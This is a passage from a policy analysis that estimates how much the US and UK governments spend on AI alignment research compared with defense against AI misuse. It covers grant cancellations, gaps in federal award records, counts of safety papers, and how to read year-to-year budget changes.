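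Canceled grants have the opposite effect, leaving announced totals too high. In April 2025 NSF canceled more than 400 grants worth about $328 million. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025), nearly two dozen of them covered disinformation, election security, cybersecurity scholarships and the protection of physical systems that computers control. If these grants were of average size, they were worth less than $20 million in total, and some had little to do with AI.

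Alignment research seems to have lost less funding to grant cancellations. The *NSF Summary* by Grant Witness, a mostly volunteer project that tracks the cancellations, lists 85 terminated computer science grants worth $44.6 million. They make up about 7 percent of the value of all terminated grants listed, while education accounts for more than half. Only a fraction of the computer science grants can have been for alignment.

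An analyst should subtract only the part of a canceled grant that NSF had not yet paid. A $1 million grant canceled after NSF has paid out $600,000 still cost the public $600,000. Physics Today reported that about $860 million remained unpaid on 1,552 canceled NSF grants at the end of August 2025.

Grants that NSF never makes could matter more for alignment than those it cancels. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that new science grants have "slowed to a trickle". Most of the US alignment estimate for 2025 is an assumed share of federal AI research, and NSF accounted for about a quarter of that research in 2024. If NSF made fewer awards than it planned, the estimate is too high, and lists of cancelled grants would not show the error.

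Ross explains that public grant records omit suspensions, even those that last indefinitely, because they are not final. In April 2026, for example, NSF suspended 18 grants to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. As of late May 2026, NSF had also not updated its list of terminated grants for almost a year.

Late publication mostly hides new programs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Defense Department procurement data appear on USAspending.gov, the official website for federal spending data, after a 90-day delay. A search in early December 2026 would therefore miss Pentagon contracts signed since early September. AI Forge, the DARPA research program, is one of the newest programs in the comparison, so if it has begun making awards, the delay makes alignment spending look smaller than it is. The delay would also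 hide a new cyber defense contract.

### Counting from award records

Most of the uncertainty in the US ratio comes from guessing what share of federal AI research is about alignment. An analyst could replace the guess by adding up individual awards. NSF's online award search includes an abstract for each grant, and UK Research and Innovation has a similar database called Gateway to Research. The analyst would search for a list of alignment terms, discard irrelevant results and total the value of the rest.

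The word "alignment" would be a poor search term by itself, because geneticists align DNA sequences and physicists align lasers. Even when the word refers to AI, it can be misleading. The NSF summary of the UCLA and Illinois project on safety constraints includes the phrase "align AI systems with human values and societal norms" in a list of benefits, alongside preventing bias and building public trust. The project does count as alignment research, but anyone could add the same phrase to an abstract about medical software. The search would also miss a study of why models give false accounts of their reasoning if its abstract never mentioned alignment.

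Misuse defense is no easier to search for, because a search for "AI" and "cyberattack" would also return many projects that use machine learning against ordinary malware.

The closest precedent for such a recount is the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, a study of AI grants from NSF's computer science directorate in fiscal 2018 through 2022. The Federation searched for broad terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which returned about 1,000 grants a year, including many that weren't about AI. It then sorted a random sample of 100 abstracts from each year by hand. Using broad terms reduces the number of relevant grants missed, and reading the abstracts removes the irrelevant ones.

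The Federation estimated that about 6 percent of the directorate's AI money went to robustness and safety, and about 2 percent to interpretability. Fairness received another 2 percent, and privacy grew from under 1 percent to about 5 or 6 percent. Programs specifically for trustworthy AI received only about $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for all of NSF's AI research. Most of the relevant grants therefore came from general programs, so a count of named programs would miss them.

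These categories are broader than alignment. Robustness includes making a vision system work in unfamiliar conditions, and one of the Federation's examples of interpretability is a study of why a program ranks some job applicants above others. The sample was also small. Even if all 500 abstracts had been about AI, 2 percent would be only ten grants, so a few unusual grants could change the result a lot.

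Reading every abstract would solve the sampling problem, and at five minutes each, one person could read 1,000 in only about two weeks. A language model could do the first sort much faster, provided that someone checked samples of both the accepted and the rejected grants. Without checking the rejected ones, the analyst wouldn't know whether the model had excluded relevant grants.

USAspending.gov covers far more agencies than NSF's search, but it is a worse place to count AI programs. GAO explains that agencies submit spending files monthly or quarterly and that the site adds award data every night. But GAO also found that agencies interpret the reporting standards differently, which can make an award's purpose hard to understand.

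Large sums are missing from the site altogether. *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to a Senate committee, identified $77.5 billion in unlisted Defense Department "other transactions" from fiscal 2021 through 2025. Other transactions are flexible agreements outside the normal rules for contracts and grants, and DARPA is one of the agencies that use them.

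Records of money that recipients pass on to others are even less reliable. GAO estimated that about 70 percent of the awards in one stage of two small-business research programs involved a subcontractor or consultant, but only 10 percent of the awards it reviewed had such payments on record. Arkin reports that GAO found a single payment elsewhere on the site listed at $1 quintillion, many times the size of the US economy.

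Recounting spending from award records would improve the alignment figure more than the misuse figure. Universities do much of the publicly funded alignment research, and NSF publishes abstracts of its grants to them. Misuse defense depends more on defense contracts, government salaries and equipment purchases, which award databases cover badly or not at all. An analyst who counted both sides this way would probably underestimate the gap.

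International comparisons are possible but less detailed. The OECD's *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* used a list of key terms to find AI projects in 13 funding databases from eight countries and the European Union. Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports the OECD's estimate that funding for these projects rose from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019, along with its warning that the estimate may not be accurate. Researchers could search the same databases for alignment terms, but they would face all the problems of a keyword search, in several languages.

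### How much AI research is about safety

Several groups have measured the safety share of AI research by counting papers, which are easier to find than budgets. The longest-running count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which trained a machine learning model to pick out safety articles from a database of about 260 million scholarly works. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 such articles from 2017 through 2022, or 2 percent of all AI research. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 from 2018 through 2023. The number of safety articles published each year roughly quadrupled over that period, but their share was still about 2 percent because the rest of AI research also grew.

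ETO defines safety very broadly. The research clusters it found include gender bias and algorithmic fairness, which few people would call alignment. Semafor noted that deciding what experts would consider "highly relevant" to safety required judgment, and ETO warns that its model sometimes includes the wrong articles.

ETO has since published data for 2019 through 2024. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. In the earlier release, Americans contributed to 30 percent of 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500. ETO also reports that American output was growing, so the American count should have risen as the six-year window moved forward. ETO probably changed its source data or its method, so comparing releases is risky.

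A narrower count gives a higher share in recent years. Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract for *Whose Safety?*, a critique of how AI safety research neglects racial harm. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Silva put fairness and the reliability of ordinary AI systems in their own categories, while ETO's definition of safety may include both. Silva's safety category covers both misuse and misalignment, so the count doesn't show how research divides between them.

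*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) has a method that could be adapted to divide grants between misuse and alignment. Its researchers compiled 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and scored the rest, so that a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword gets 0.75. With keywords for misuse and alignment, the same formula would give each grant's share. The shares would be consistent and easy to check, but they would measure the vocabulary of abstracts, which may not reflect how grantees spend the money.

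| Count | What it covers | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Money for AI grants in one NSF directorate | 2018–2022 | 6% robustness and safety, 2% interpretability |
| ETO | AI articles worldwide | 2018–2023 | 2% safety, broadly defined |
| Silva | Papers at ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% safety, including misuse |

All of these shares are above the 1 percent used to calculate the US ratio of 7.7 for 2025. Using 2 percent would lower the ratio to 4.2, and using the Federation's combined 8 percent for robustness and interpretability would lower it to 1.1. Each of these categories is broader than alignment, so 8 percent is almost certainly too high. But 2 percent is believable, and the Federation's count is the best evidence for it because it is the only one that measures public money.

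### From spending to priorities

A spending gap is weak evidence that a government cares less about one danger, though people often read it that way. Spending depends on what things cost as well as on how much the buyer cares about them. A household, for example, can worry about fire and still spend far more on rent than on smoke alarms.

The largest ratios are seriously flawed as a measure of priorities because they include biodefense and cyber defense agencies that existed before modern AI. Most of these agencies' budgets would be the same without AI, because governments would still have to defend against natural epidemics and ordinary hackers. This is true even if officials know that the agencies also protect against AI misuse. The ratio of 488 counts these agencies in full, and only on the misuse side, so it is no evidence of what governments think about AI.

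The high cost of stockpiles weakens the same ratios. It has little effect on the ratio of 7.7, because cybersecurity research makes up 91 percent of its misuse total. That ratio has other weaknesses, but it mostly compares research with research.

The remaining objections are about how to interpret the sums. Alignment might get less money because it has too few good projects or qualified researchers. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for about 60 awards, which is some evidence against this. But about seven in eight failed the UK AI Security Institute's first assessment of relevance, feasibility and the team's ability, so the number of applications overstates the supply of good projects. The shortlist suggests there is room for a larger fund, perhaps twice the size, but it is little evidence for or against one a hundred times larger.

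Researchers seem able to move into the field quickly. Silva's percentages imply about 35 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020 and nearly 1,300 in 2025. Much of that growth may be work on misuse or old topics under a new label, but it is hard to explain if the supply of researchers is fixed.

In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) proposes a much larger increase. If 11 countries with AI safety institutes, or plans for them, added 1 percent of their research spending to a common fund, world spending on alignment would rise almost tenfold. Fox concedes that alignment may be unsolvable, but argues that policymakers would learn something important even from a well-funded failure. That is a good reason for governments to spend more than they do now, though it doesn't show that universities and institutes could hire enough capable people to use ten times as much.

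AI companies already pay for alignment research, so governments might reasonably leave it to them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 255 papers on safety and reliability from AI companies and 438 from universities from January 2020 through March 2025, with credit for joint papers divided between them. These papers made up 20 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI and 14 percent of the universities'. Testing and alignment were the most common subjects, while the companies published little about risks that appear after a system is in use.

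Few dollar figures are available for company research. Fox estimated in March 2025 that companies, governments, universities and charities together spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. That limit includes $176 million for industry, universities and charities, $100 million for government institutes, and a generous margin for error. Company spending has probably grown since then. Even so, US and UK public spending on alignment, estimated at about $60 million a year, would be more than a token contribution, at 15 percent of Fox's upper limit.

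Company spending on alignment is a reason for governments to spend less on it only if companies study the problems that most need solving. Companies have a strong interest in making their own products obey users, and less interest in research that would delay a release or mainly help competitors. The Federation of American Scientists argues that industry may neglect some research on trustworthy AI because it lacks incentives to do it. Companies also pay for misuse defenses, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, so it would be unfair to account for private spending on alignment but not on misuse.

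Governments can also act by making rules. Under the new DNA screening policy, suppliers will pay most of the cost of checking orders. A government could similarly require AI developers to test their models for signs that people might lose control of them. A comparison of budgets would count only the salaries of the officials who enforce such rules. A government can therefore have a strong policy and a small budget, though for both misuse and alignment it still needs people with the expertise to write the tests and judge the results.

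### Why yearly changes may say more

A year-to-year change in a budget is closer to a current choice than the budget's level, which reflects decades of decisions, many of them about other problems. If a government spends $938 million on a stockpile in both years, the stockpile makes up most of the level but adds nothing to the change. Secret spending doesn't affect the change either, as long as it stays constant. If public misuse spending rises from $200 million to $220 million and another $50 million is secret in both years, the total still rises by $20 million.

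Recent and proposed budget changes suggest that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom is adding to the area its spending levels appear to favor. In the United States, misuse defense gets more money than alignment by most counts, but the White House wants to cut CISA by $707 million and ASPR by about $356 million in fiscal 2027. It also wants to add $16 million for CAISI, whose work is relevant to both areas. In the United Kingdom, alignment gets at least as much as misuse defense under most counting rules, but the AI Security Institute's budget is falling by 9 percent, and ARIA has moved money from an alignment program toward security tools.

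Changes in spending also need careful reading. The American figures are requests, which Congress may reject. Alignment spending is so small that a single grant round can double it one year and halve it the next. A three- or four-year average would be more reliable, but most dedicated programs are too new to have one.

Hidden spending may also change from year to year. The Department of War wants 58 percent more for classified research in fiscal 2027 than it has for 2026. If any of the extra $21.5 billion is for AI misuse defense, the public figures could show a cut even though total spending on it rose.
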